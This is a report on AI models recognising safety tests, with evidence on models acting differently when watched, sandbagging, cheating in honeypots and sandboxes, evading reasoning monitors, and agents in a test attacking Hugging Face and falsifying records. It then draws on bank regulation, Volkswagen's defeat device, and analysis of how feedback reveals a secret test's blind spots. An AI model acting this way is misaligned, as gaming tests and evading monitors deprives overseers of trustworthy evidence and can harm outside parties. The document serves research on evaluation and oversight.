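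The trend in what models write about being tested is less clear for OpenAI. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or mentioned them less. In November 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported more signs of awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also reports that the newer model is better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can keep things out of its reasoning, how often it mentions tests is a less reliable measure of how often it recognises them.

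Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can tell when they are being tested. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### When misbehaviour falls as awareness rises

When a model can tell that it is being tested, it is hard to know whether safety training has worked. OpenAI, working with Apollo Research, trained two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before they acted. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests might account for some of this improvement.

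Models can become more aware that they are being tested even without training against scheming. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which models mentioned tests more often as reinforcement learning went on. These mentions increased greatly after training aimed only at making a model more capable.

Anthropic's recent results raise the same difficulty. Anthropic put its models in over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a model away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, a more restricted version of the same model, were more likely than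 any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Awareness of being tested probably doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.2's low rate, because Opus 5.5 had a similar rate (3.3%) and showed less awareness in its audits.

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. The low scores would then falsely reassure developers about the model's dangerous abilities.

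### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Researchers can test whether awareness affects a model's behaviour by adding remarks about a test to its reasoning, or removing them, and observing what it does next. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reviews studies with conflicting results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that stated awareness had little effect on how several reasoning models behaved on benchmarks, while Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites an earlier study by Schoen and colleagues (2025), in which such edits changed how often models took covert actions. The three studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so their findings could all be correct.

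A null result in these experiments doesn't rule out an effect of awareness. The model may have recognized the test and adjusted its plan before remarking on it, in which case deleting the remark changes nothing. Researchers have also trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work, and the models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test.

A simpler approach is to tell the model outright that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this in a honeypot, a test that offers a tempting chance to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also rarely cheated in most other honeypots, but it cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark whose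 scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. A model that is told about a test also may not act like one that has worked it out.

Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in roughly similar real programming sessions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models mentioned being tested in 57–84% of test cases and 5–24% of real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

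The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. In both cases they had noticed the test, but they expected to be graded on different things. The comparison doesn't prove that the guess caused the difference, since the cases that looked most like planted instructions may also have had the least convincing warnings. The test was still useful for ranking models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores on it generally did better in real use too.

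In an Anthropic experiment, Qi and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that the model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. A model like this would look more dangerous in an obvious test than in ordinary use, though it would also be dangerous in real work that resembled a graded task.

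### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that knew they were in a test attacked a real company. OpenAI had given many agents hacking exercises to complete in isolation from one another. Some of the exercises were impossible because of design mistakes. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

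*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check.

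The agents knew that they were being scored, and they had a detailed but partly wrong understanding of the scorer. This awareness did not restrain them, because they were trying to satisfy the scorer, not the people who ran the test. The check they imagined did not deter them from cheating either, and it gave them a reason to learn more about the scorer and look for ways to falsify their own records. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

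METR inferred the agents' motives from their reasoning and messages. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The investigators' data also lacked a small part of the activity.

### More realistic tests

Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise, for example by removing users' identities from real conversations and having a new model continue them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected a test about as often in these replays as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the new rate better than two simpler methods in 12 of 15 comparisons. One assumed that the previous model's rate would continue,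 and the other used deliberately challenging prompts.

Replaying work that involves tools is harder, because another model has to simulate the tools' responses. OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal that the task is a test, and that a test that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

Even a flawless imitation may not be enough if the situation itself is unusual. Suppose a model takes part in 1,000 real sessions for every test, and an unguarded password to a sensitive system turns up in one test in ten but only one real session in 100,000. When the model finds such a password, the probability that it is in a test is

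0.1 / (0.1 + 1,000 × 0.00001) = 91%

Even in a flawless simulation, the model can work out that it is being tested if it has a rough idea of what developers like to test. Developers could make a password less of a clue by including one in fewer tests, but they would then learn less about what the model does when it finds one.

### Suppressing the sense of being tested

Researchers can also try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested, then see whether it behaves differently. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes Anthropic's use of this approach. If the model misbehaves more, it may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. But the intervention may also have damaged its judgment or weakened its tendency to refuse, which researchers have found to be associated with awareness of being tested.

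*Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a forum discussion, considers how to tell whether a model misbehaves more because an intervention changed its awareness of being tested or because of general damage. Anthropic compared its intervention with random changes to the model's internal activity, and one participant suggests choosing random changes that impair performance as much as the intervention does. If only the intervention increases misbehaviour, general damage is a less likely explanation. Another participant objects that Anthropic hasn't rerun all its alignment tests this way.

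If misbehaviour does not increase after an intervention meant to suppress the model's recognition of the test, the result is harder to interpret than an increase would be. The model may be well behaved, or the intervention may have left that recognition intact. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* notes that researchers may be able to detect a representation without being able to change the model's behaviour by intervening on it.

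To check whether suppression can work, researchers have used a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known quirk. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes one that adds labels for data types to its code when it classifies its situation as a test rather than real use. Pushing its internal state towards real use made it add fewer labels, as intended. But a planted quirk may be easier to switch off than one that arose in ordinary training, just as the probe that Wen and colleagues tested detected planted flaws but missed unintended ones.

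Developers can compare the results of either method with what a model later does in real use, as OpenAI did for warnings. This works for common misbehaviour, but not for a harm so serious that developers must rule it out before release.

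## Regulators and firms that know the regulator's model

Governments have long overseen companies that know more than they do. A water company knows its own costs better than the agency that sets its prices, and a bank knows its borrowers better than its supervisor does. Economists have worked out how well a regulator can do despite knowing less than the firm. The regulator is in a weaker position when the firm also knows exactly how she will use its reports.

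### Paying a firm to reveal its costs

Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, studied a regulator who can't observe a monopoly's costs. She asks the firm what its costs are, then sets its price and subsidy according to the answer. She must set them so that the firm doesn't make a loss and can't gain by misreporting.

*Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation* (Armstrong and Sappington, 2005) gives a version with two possible costs. Suppose the firm's cost per unit is either €20 or €40, with equal probability, and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of €p. The regulator cares only about customers, who fund any subsidy to the firm and receive any fee it pays.

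If the regulator set the price equal to the reported cost, a firm with costs of €20 per unit would report €40, sell 60 units and make €1,200. To get an honest report, she has to let the firm earn as much by telling the truth, for instance by setting a price of €20 and paying a subsidy of €1,200, which is the firm's information rent.

She can reduce the rent by making the false claim less profitable. Suppose she sets a price of €60 for any firm that reports high costs. A high-cost firm sells 40 units and makes €800, which she takes as a fee. A low-cost firm making the same claim would make €1,600 and keep €800 after the fee. A subsidy of €800 is now enough to get it to report its costs truthfully.

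| | Price of €40 for a firm reporting high costs | Price of €60 for a firm reporting high costs |
|---|---|---|
| Low-cost firm's rent | €1,200 | €800 |
| Customers' gain if costs are low | €2,000 | €2,400 |
| Customers' gain if costs are high | €1,800 | €1,600 |
| Customers' average gain | €1,900 | €2,000 |

(The customers' gain is what their purchases are worth to them minus everything they pay.) The higher price is wasteful if the firm really has high costs, because some customers go without something they value at more than it costs to make. The regulator accepts this waste because it saves her more on the rent. In general, her best price for a firm that reports high costs is

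high cost + (φ / (1 − φ)) × (1 − α) × cost difference

where φ is the probability that costs are low and α is how much she values a euro of profit compared with a euro for customers. In the example, φ is 1/2 and α is 0, which gives €60. If she thought there was only a 20% chance of low costs, she would set the price at €45. If she valued profit as much as customers' money, she would leave it at €40 and pay the full rent.

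Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole (1986) considered a regulator who can see a firm's final costs but not how hard it worked to reduce them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2014) highlighted this work when it awarded Tirole the economics prize. The following figures apply to a simple version of the problem that Georgiadis solves in his lecture notes, *Module 3*. A job would cost an efficient firm €200 million and an inefficient one €240 million if neither tried to save money. A firm would need €50 million in compensation for the effort of saving €100 million, and this compensation grows with the square of the saving.

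Suppose the regulator asks a firm that claims to be inefficient to save €100 million, and pays it €50 million for the effort. An efficient firm could make the same claim, reach the same final cost by saving only €60 million, and keep €32 million of the payment as rent. If the regulator asks for a saving of only €60 million and pays €18 million, the efficient firm's rent falls to €16 million, but she pays €8 million more in total if the firm really is inefficient. If both types are equally likely, the lower target is her best compromise.

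Audits can also help. *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984) models a regulator that audits a firm when it reports high costs and orders a refund if its costs turn out lower than its report implied.

### What this regulator already knows

The regulator in these models doesn't know the firm's type, but she can predict what each type will do. Armstrong and Sappington say this part of the theory assumes she is well informed about the structure of the situation and about exactly what she doesn't know.

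With that knowledge, the regulator's ignorance of the firm's costs may not matter. Suppose a firm with costs of €20 per unit always has fixed costs €1,400 higher than a firm with costs of €40 per unit. If the firm with the lower unit cost reports the higher one, it gains €1,200 on the 60 units it sells but loses €1,400 because it must also claim lower fixed costs. If the firm with the higher unit cost reports the lower one, it gains €1,400 from claiming higher fixed costs but loses €1,600 on its sales. Neither firm has a reason to lie, so the regulator can set the price equal to the true unit cost and pay no rent.

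The regulator does worse if she has overlooked a type. In the example without fixed costs, the firm might have found a way to make each unit for €5, which she has never considered. It could then report costs of €20, accept the €800 subsidy and earn €2,000 in total. She would have no reason to suspect anything, because the report is one she expected. The firm would have no reason to correct her, as in Francetich and Schipper's model of a buyer who has overlooked only low costs.

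### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank's capital is the money from its owners that absorbs its losses. The Basel agreements, the international standards for bank regulation, require more capital for riskier loans. The first agreement, in 1988, put loans into broad categories with fixed requirements. Banks could earn more by choosing the riskiest loans in a category, which paid more interest but needed no extra capital. Basel II, which Germany adopted in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks estimate risk with their own models, once supervisors had approved them.

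The most important estimate is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A published formula turns it into a capital requirement, so the bank can calculate exactly how much capital any estimate will save it. The supervisor can't predict the bank's estimates nearly as well. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) reports that many banks have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters.

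Behn and colleagues studied German banks' corporate loans up to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved their models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans and not for others. The researchers could therefore compare two banks' estimates for the same company in the same year when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Those estimates were 22–29% lower, enough to reduce the requirement by 12.5–17.5%.

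The companies were not actually safer. Loans whose capital requirements depended on the banks' estimates had similar or higher losses and interest rates, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it. Using actual default rates in the formula would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. The gap was larger where banks had more discretion over their models.

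Even so, the banks may not have deliberately falsified anything. Behn and colleagues found no significant change in the estimates when existing loans moved to the new rules. But by 2009, the underestimate was about 0.8 percentage points larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before it. The researchers say that their paper is not about outright fraud, and that the reform seems to have made banks' models less accurate by changing the banks' incentives. This resembles the exploitation by selection that can arise in AI training, although loan officers, unlike a training process, may have understood what was happening.

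### Different estimates for the same loan

In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared risk estimates from 15 very large banks that reported to American regulators. They used syndicated loans, which several banks fund together, so each bank had to estimate the same borrower's risk at the same time. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69% above it.

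Banks with less capital tended to report less risk. Across whole portfolios, banks' estimated default rates differed by up to one percentage point, enough to improve a typical loan portfolio's capital ratio by up to a third.

Such a comparison can't show which bank is right. But Plosser and Santos also found that a bank's estimates tended to fall relative to others' when its own capital ratio fell. A consistently more optimistic outlook at low-capital banks wouldn't explain this. Those banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, as if the banks had left out information they used to set those rates.

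The two studies disagree about where the bias is greatest. Behn and colleagues found the most underreporting for safe borrowers, and argued that even a small reduction in a low estimate saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos found a stronger link between low capital and low estimates for risky borrowers, and argued that a high estimate has to fall further to save the same amount. Both arguments rest on the same feature of the formula, so where the bias is greatest is weak evidence of a motive. The link between low estimates and banks' need for capital is stronger evidence, because both studies found it.

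### Trading losses and delayed penalties

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied banks' trading in shares, bonds and other assets. For this trading, a bank reports its value at risk, the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank that reports accurately would exceed its figure 0.63 times per quarter on average. Regulators can count these breaches without understanding the bank's model.

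The researchers collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. Breaches averaged 0.09 per quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 during it, although the overall average of 0.54 looks like the record of accurate banks. A bank that started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. The reports were least informative when the whole financial system was under stress and regulators most needed them, because this relationship was stronger then.

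Regulators do penalise breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year must hold capital equal to three times its reported risk, and the multiplier rises to four for a bank with ten or more. But the penalty comes later, and may not come at all if markets stay calm, so a bank that is short of capital today may take the chance.

Five breaches bring closer scrutiny as well as a higher multiplier, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another. A bank that has just passed the threshold has less reason, because it has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the following quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues take this as evidence that banks were responding to the rule, assuming that model quality doesn't change abruptly at the threshold.

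An honest bank can have a breach when markets move unexpectedly, so a breach doesn't prove underreporting. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* describes a penalty that followed a quarter of exceptional volatility, which began around the time of the April 2025 American tariff announcement. A bank can also report less risk without falsifying a figure. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that reported risk varies with choices such as the simulation method and how much past data a bank uses, and that banks with little capital choose less conservative methods.

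In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules, such as a leverage ratio, which requires capital in proportion to a bank's total assets regardless of their risk. A bank can't lower this requirement by changing its default estimates. But a rule that ignores risk gives banks a reason to choose riskier loans, which was the problem Basel II was meant to solve.

### Volkswagen and the road test

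Some firms exploit their knowledge of when or how a regulator will measure them. A factory that can predict inspections can pollute between them, and Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* raises the concern that banks will reverse-engineer the models behind supervisors' stress tests. Volkswagen built cars that could detect when they were undergoing an emissions test.

American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and the air pressure. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A stricter limit or more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed the difference.

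Outsiders found the problem by measuring emissions on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars with portable equipment. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. The BMW's result made it unlikely that the equipment was faulty or that no diesel could meet the limit on the road.

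The researchers didn't need to know how the software worked, because they could measure the harm directly in conditions that it treated as ordinary driving. Their results didn't prove that Volkswagen had cheated, and the company at first blamed technical faults. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. Before that admission, an employee had disobeyed supervisors by telling California's regulators that the cars behaved differently in tests, according to the facts Volkswagen accepted in its 2017 guilty plea.

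### How far the comparison extends to AI

People already use human organisations as a guide to overseeing AI. Rauba and colleagues borrow from principal-agent theory, and Google DeepMind's safety case relied on a comparison with the oversight of employees.

The comparison with banks is closest when regulators are overseeing an AI company. Developers test their own models and report the results, much as banks estimate their own risk, and they may have some of the same reasons to choose favourable methods. A regulator could ask several companies to evaluate the same model, as American regulators ask several banks about the same loan. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons may lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report, and AI companies could do the same.

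Overseers could also adapt the German comparison to an AI. They could ask it to assess the same program twice, once when its answer decides whether the program is released and once when its answer has no effect. A consistent difference would suggest the stakes are affecting its answers. But the method only works if the AI has no reason to distort the answer that doesn't count. An AI that predicted the comparison could give the same false answer both times.

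A large deception by a firm usually needs several employees to keep quiet, and any of them can disagree with their employer, fear prison or decide to talk. A prosecutor can offer one a lighter sentence for evidence against the others. An AI has no employees to question, and nobody knows whether threatening it with punishment would have a similar effect.

Developers do have some investigative tools that regulators of firms lack. They can save an AI's exact state, run it through the same situation a thousand times and examine its internal activity. They may also have a complete record of its messages, though the record is less useful if the AI expects people to read it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

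Comparing many firms works partly because the firms differ. Well-capitalised banks had less reason to understate risk, so their estimates helped to reveal the bias in other banks' estimates. Copies of one AI don't provide independent opinions, and even different models can share blind spots.

The bank researchers also had a good idea of what the banks wanted. Because capital is expensive, the researchers looked for bias where a low estimate would save the most capital, and checked whether the bias grew when a bank was short of capital. An overseer who doesn't know what an AI is trying to achieve will find it harder to tell which of its reports to doubt.

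## Whether to keep the test secret

German banks could calculate how much capital a lower risk estimate would save them because the formula was public. A supervisor might try to prevent this by hiding the formula. Secrecy here means hiding a fixed rule, which is different from choosing checks at random. A manager who always checks the taxi receipts and tells nobody relies on secrecy. If she instead picks ten receipts at random, her staff can know her method without knowing which ones she will pick.

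### Gaming and excessive caution

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) compares the drawbacks of hiding a bank regulator's model with those of revealing it. In a stress test, the regulator uses the model to estimate how a bank would fare in a crisis. The paper considers a bank that chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only her model's imperfect forecast. The bank always prefers the risky asset, but society benefits from that choice only if the asset would be worth enough in a crisis.

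The regulator first commits to a passing mark and decides whether the bank will see her forecast. The bank then chooses an asset, and she tests it. The safe asset always passes, and the risky one passes if its forecast reaches the mark. A bank that fails must switch to the safe asset and bears a cost c, such as a fall in its share price. It therefore takes the risky asset if

p × u − (1 − p) × c ≥ 0

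where p is its chance of passing and u is its gain if it passes. When the bank can see the forecast, p is either 1 or 0. It then invests in anything that will pass, including assets it knows to be bad.

Suppose bad, fair and good assets are equally likely, and the bank gains €10 million if a risky asset passes and loses €15 million if it fails. Without seeing the forecast, the bank invests only if the asset has at least a 60% chance of passing.

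| Asset | Value to society | Chance of a high forecast | Chance of a middling forecast | Chance of a low forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −€10 million | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Fair | €10 million | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Good | €20 million | 80% | 10% | 10% |

A strict test passes only high forecasts. If it is secret, the bank avoids fair assets as well as bad ones, because a fair asset has only a 50% chance of passing. A lenient test also passes middling forecasts, which raises a fair asset's chance to 70%. The bank then invests in fair assets but still avoids bad ones, which have a 40% chance of passing.

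| | Average value to society if the test is public | Average value to society if the test is secret |
|---|---|---|
| Strict test | €6.3 million | €5.3 million |
| Lenient test | €7.0 million | €8.3 million |

Publishing the strict test helps because it stops the bank from being too cautious, but making the test easier and keeping it secret works better. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the passing mark freely always does better by hiding her forecast than by revealing it.

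The result can reverse if very different banks must meet the same pass mark. Suppose half of the banks lose nothing by failing the test and the other half couldn't survive failing. Under the lenient secret test, the banks with nothing to lose invest in everything and the others invest in nothing, for an average value of €3.5 million. Publishing the test would restore the average to €7.0 million. Passing every bank automatically would also make the cautious banks invest, but the average would be only €6.7 million.

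### Telling the bank only part of the result

Revealing some forecasts can be better than revealing all or none of them. Suppose failing costs every bank only €5 million, so a one-in-three chance of passing is enough for a bank to invest. Under the lenient secret test, banks now invest in bad assets too. The strict test would deter this, but it would also reject fair and good assets with middling forecasts. With either test, the average value is €7.0 million.

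The regulator can improve on this by keeping the lenient test and telling the bank only when a forecast is high. If the bank hears nothing, the forecast is middling or low, and a bad asset's chance of passing falls to 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%. The bank then leaves bad assets alone but still invests in fair and good ones, whose chances of passing are 40% and 50%. It still games the test when it hears that a forecast is high, but the average value rises to €7.7 million.

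Leitner and Williams find that partial disclosure tends to be best when failing costs a bank little or the bank has a strong appetite for risk. When failing is costly, a secret test that is easy to pass is enough. The regulator also has to keep her promise to announce high forecasts, although she would prefer to stay silent each time because silence makes the bank more careful. An overseer applying this to an AI would need to know how much the AI minds failing, and she may have no good way to find out.

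Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied an agent who has several tasks and knows more about them than the principal does. They identified conditions under which the principal gains by choosing at random between two pay schemes. For example, a teacher may know which of two subjects his class finds easier. If his bonus depends on the total marks, he can teach only that subject. If it depends on one subject and he doesn't know which, he has a reason to teach both. This works only if he dislikes risk, since a teacher who cared only about his average bonus would still concentrate on the easier subject.

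A regulator may also have to decide how much of a bank's information to demand. Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) show, according to Leitner and Williams, that it is sometimes best to let a bank keep two risk models, a less informative one for the regulator and a better one for its own investments. If the regulator monitored the bank closely enough to find the better model and used it against the bank, the bank would have less reason to build it.

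### The Federal Reserve's decision to publish

The US Federal Reserve tests the largest banks every year with its own models. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2025), since 2020 it has used the results to help set each bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital the bank must hold, instead of to decide whether the bank passes. A bank that misjudges the models therefore faces a higher capital requirement, a more gradual penalty than the one in Leitner and Williams's model.

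Banks could see descriptions of the models but not enough to reproduce them. In December 2024, their trade associations sued. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, recounts in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that they wanted the public to be able to comment on the models and scenarios before the Federal Reserve used them. Their argument was about due process, since the results determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks had also complained for years that they couldn't predict the results, which led them to hold more capital and pay out less to shareholders.

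In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models. The documents would generally include equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions, limitations and the alternatives considered, according to an internal memo (Federal Reserve, 2025). In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, another governor, Waller (2025), expected publication to make the process fairer and bring in feedback that would improve the models.

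Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, opposed the proposal on ten grounds. He expected banks to move into assets whose risks the models underestimate. He also expected banks to object to the models only where the models require more capital, so each round of comments could weaken the test. Banks might also neglect their own risk models and crowd into the same favoured assets. The proposal acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. If publication turned out to be a mistake, it could not be reversed, because banks would already have the information.

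The package also changed the models themselves. Barr calculated that three of the new models would have raised the estimate of banks' capital after a crisis by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The proposal said changes to a fourth model, for revenue, would largely offset this, but he doubted the offset would last. These effects come from making the models easier rather than from publishing them, so a fall in capital requirements wouldn't by itself show that banks had gamed the test.

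Barr's best example of gaming also shows the limits of secrecy. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term protection against a deep recession like the ones in the tests. The protection was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, renewing it would have been prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice, but the banks had managed it without the full models because they needed only a rough idea of the scenario.

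The two sides also disagree about whether caution is harmful. Leitner and Williams consider it harmful when it stops a bank from making a good investment. The banks made a similar complaint about holding extra capital. Barr values the capital that banks hold above the requirement, and fears that predictable tests will shrink it.

### What the Federal Reserve has decided since

In February 2026, the Federal Reserve's board voted to keep the existing capital buffers until 2027. Bloomberg's *Fed Unveils Stress Test Criteria as Agency Overhauls Exams* (2026) quotes Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, as saying that waiting would let the board correct deficiencies in the models after hearing from the public. Barr dissented because the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' current risks (*Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, 2026). *Banks ace stress test, but no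 capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since the 2020 reform. This is little evidence about whether banks gamed the test, because the results would not change the buffers and the models had also changed.

The board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public can now comment each year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that the rules also settle the models for the 2027 test. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing the total.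 Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count, which should make it harder to pass by hedging against a single shock.

Barr dissented again. The trade groups dropped their lawsuit on 3 December, according to *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul* (Hill, 2026). The 2027 test will give the first useful evidence of how banks respond to published models when their capital requirements are at stake.

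Barr proposed separating the tests from capital requirements. The legal case for publishing the models would then disappear, and banks would gain less by gaming the tests. But the Federal Reserve would have to set capital requirements mostly by general rules, which would fit individual banks less well.

### How feedback reveals a secret rule

Leitner and Williams model a single test and leave repeated tests to future work. A subject that takes many tests can learn a secret rule from the results. Each result is either a pass or a fail, so a subject can use n results to distinguish at most 2ⁿ possible rules. If the secret is a passing mark set at one of 1,024 levels, and the subject can choose what level to submit, it can find the mark in ten tests by submitting the middle level of the remaining range each time.

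If the subject expects to pass with probability q, a result gives it on average

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit of information when both outcomes are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits when one of them has a 99% chance. A score from 0 to 100 can carry up to 6.7 bits, so an overseer who reports detailed scores may give away her rule several times faster than one who reports only passes and fails.

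An agent can exploit a test's blind spot without learning the whole rule. Suppose there are 20 types of flaw and the test misses two of them. There are 190 possible pairs, so identifying both for certain can take at least eight pass-or-fail results. But an agent that submits one type at a time, in random order, needs only seven submissions on average to find a flaw that passes. The agent can then use that flaw every time if the rule stays fixed.

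Secrecy helps much less if the agent already predicts the overseer well. Suppose it knows what people usually miss and has correctly narrowed the 20 types to four that include both missed ones. It will then need fewer than two submissions on average to get one past her. The overseer also loses most of her warning, because the average number of failed submissions before the first success drops from six to less than one.

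Leitner and Williams mention a similar possibility for banks. If the test is easy enough to predict, a bank may build a model only to predict it and never learn how risky its assets are. Publishing the regulator's model could then be better, because it would at least save the bank the wasted effort. Attempts to learn a secret rule can also do harm. In the Hugging Face incident, agents attacked a company, apparently to find out how their scorer worked.

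Banks learn slowly because they take the main test once a year, although they can study one another's published results. An AI in training may receive thousands of verdicts in a day, and copies of it could pool what they learn. An overseer can slow this learning by allowing fewer attempts or giving less feedback, but an honest developer will find a model harder to fix if told only that it failed.

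Developers often keep a held-out test, a set of questions that they don't use in training. It can leak through their own choices even if no model ever sees the results. Suppose each flawed version of a model has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a developer tries 20 such versions independently and releases one that passes, the chance that at least one will pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Replacing the test after each use makes old results less useful to an AI only if the new test misses different flaws. If the same people write both tests and overlook the same things, an AI that has learned to exploit the first may pass the second without any feedback from it.

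## Random checks and what prediction cannot defeat

An overseer who checks at random can publish her method, because an agent can't learn the result of a coin toss before it happens. If she relied on a secret rule instead, the agent could learn it from feedback.

### The minimax theorem

In matching pennies, two players each secretly set a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them. The first player wins €1 from the second if the coins match and pays the second €1 if they don't. If the second player can predict the first player's choice, he wins every round. But if she tosses her coin instead of choosing, he will win only half the time, even if he knows she is tossing it.

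The odds have to be even. If she shows heads with probability x, her average gain is 2x − 1 when he shows heads and 1 − 2x when he shows tails. An opponent who knows x will pick whichever is worse for her. If x is 0.6, he shows tails every time and she loses an average of €0.20 per round. If x is 1/2, her average gain is zero whatever he shows, so knowing x doesn't help him.

A plan that assigns a probability to each move is called a mixed strategy. In 1928, the mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which covers every game in which two players have a finite number of moves and one player's gain is the other's loss:

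max over x of (min over y of V(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of V(x, y))

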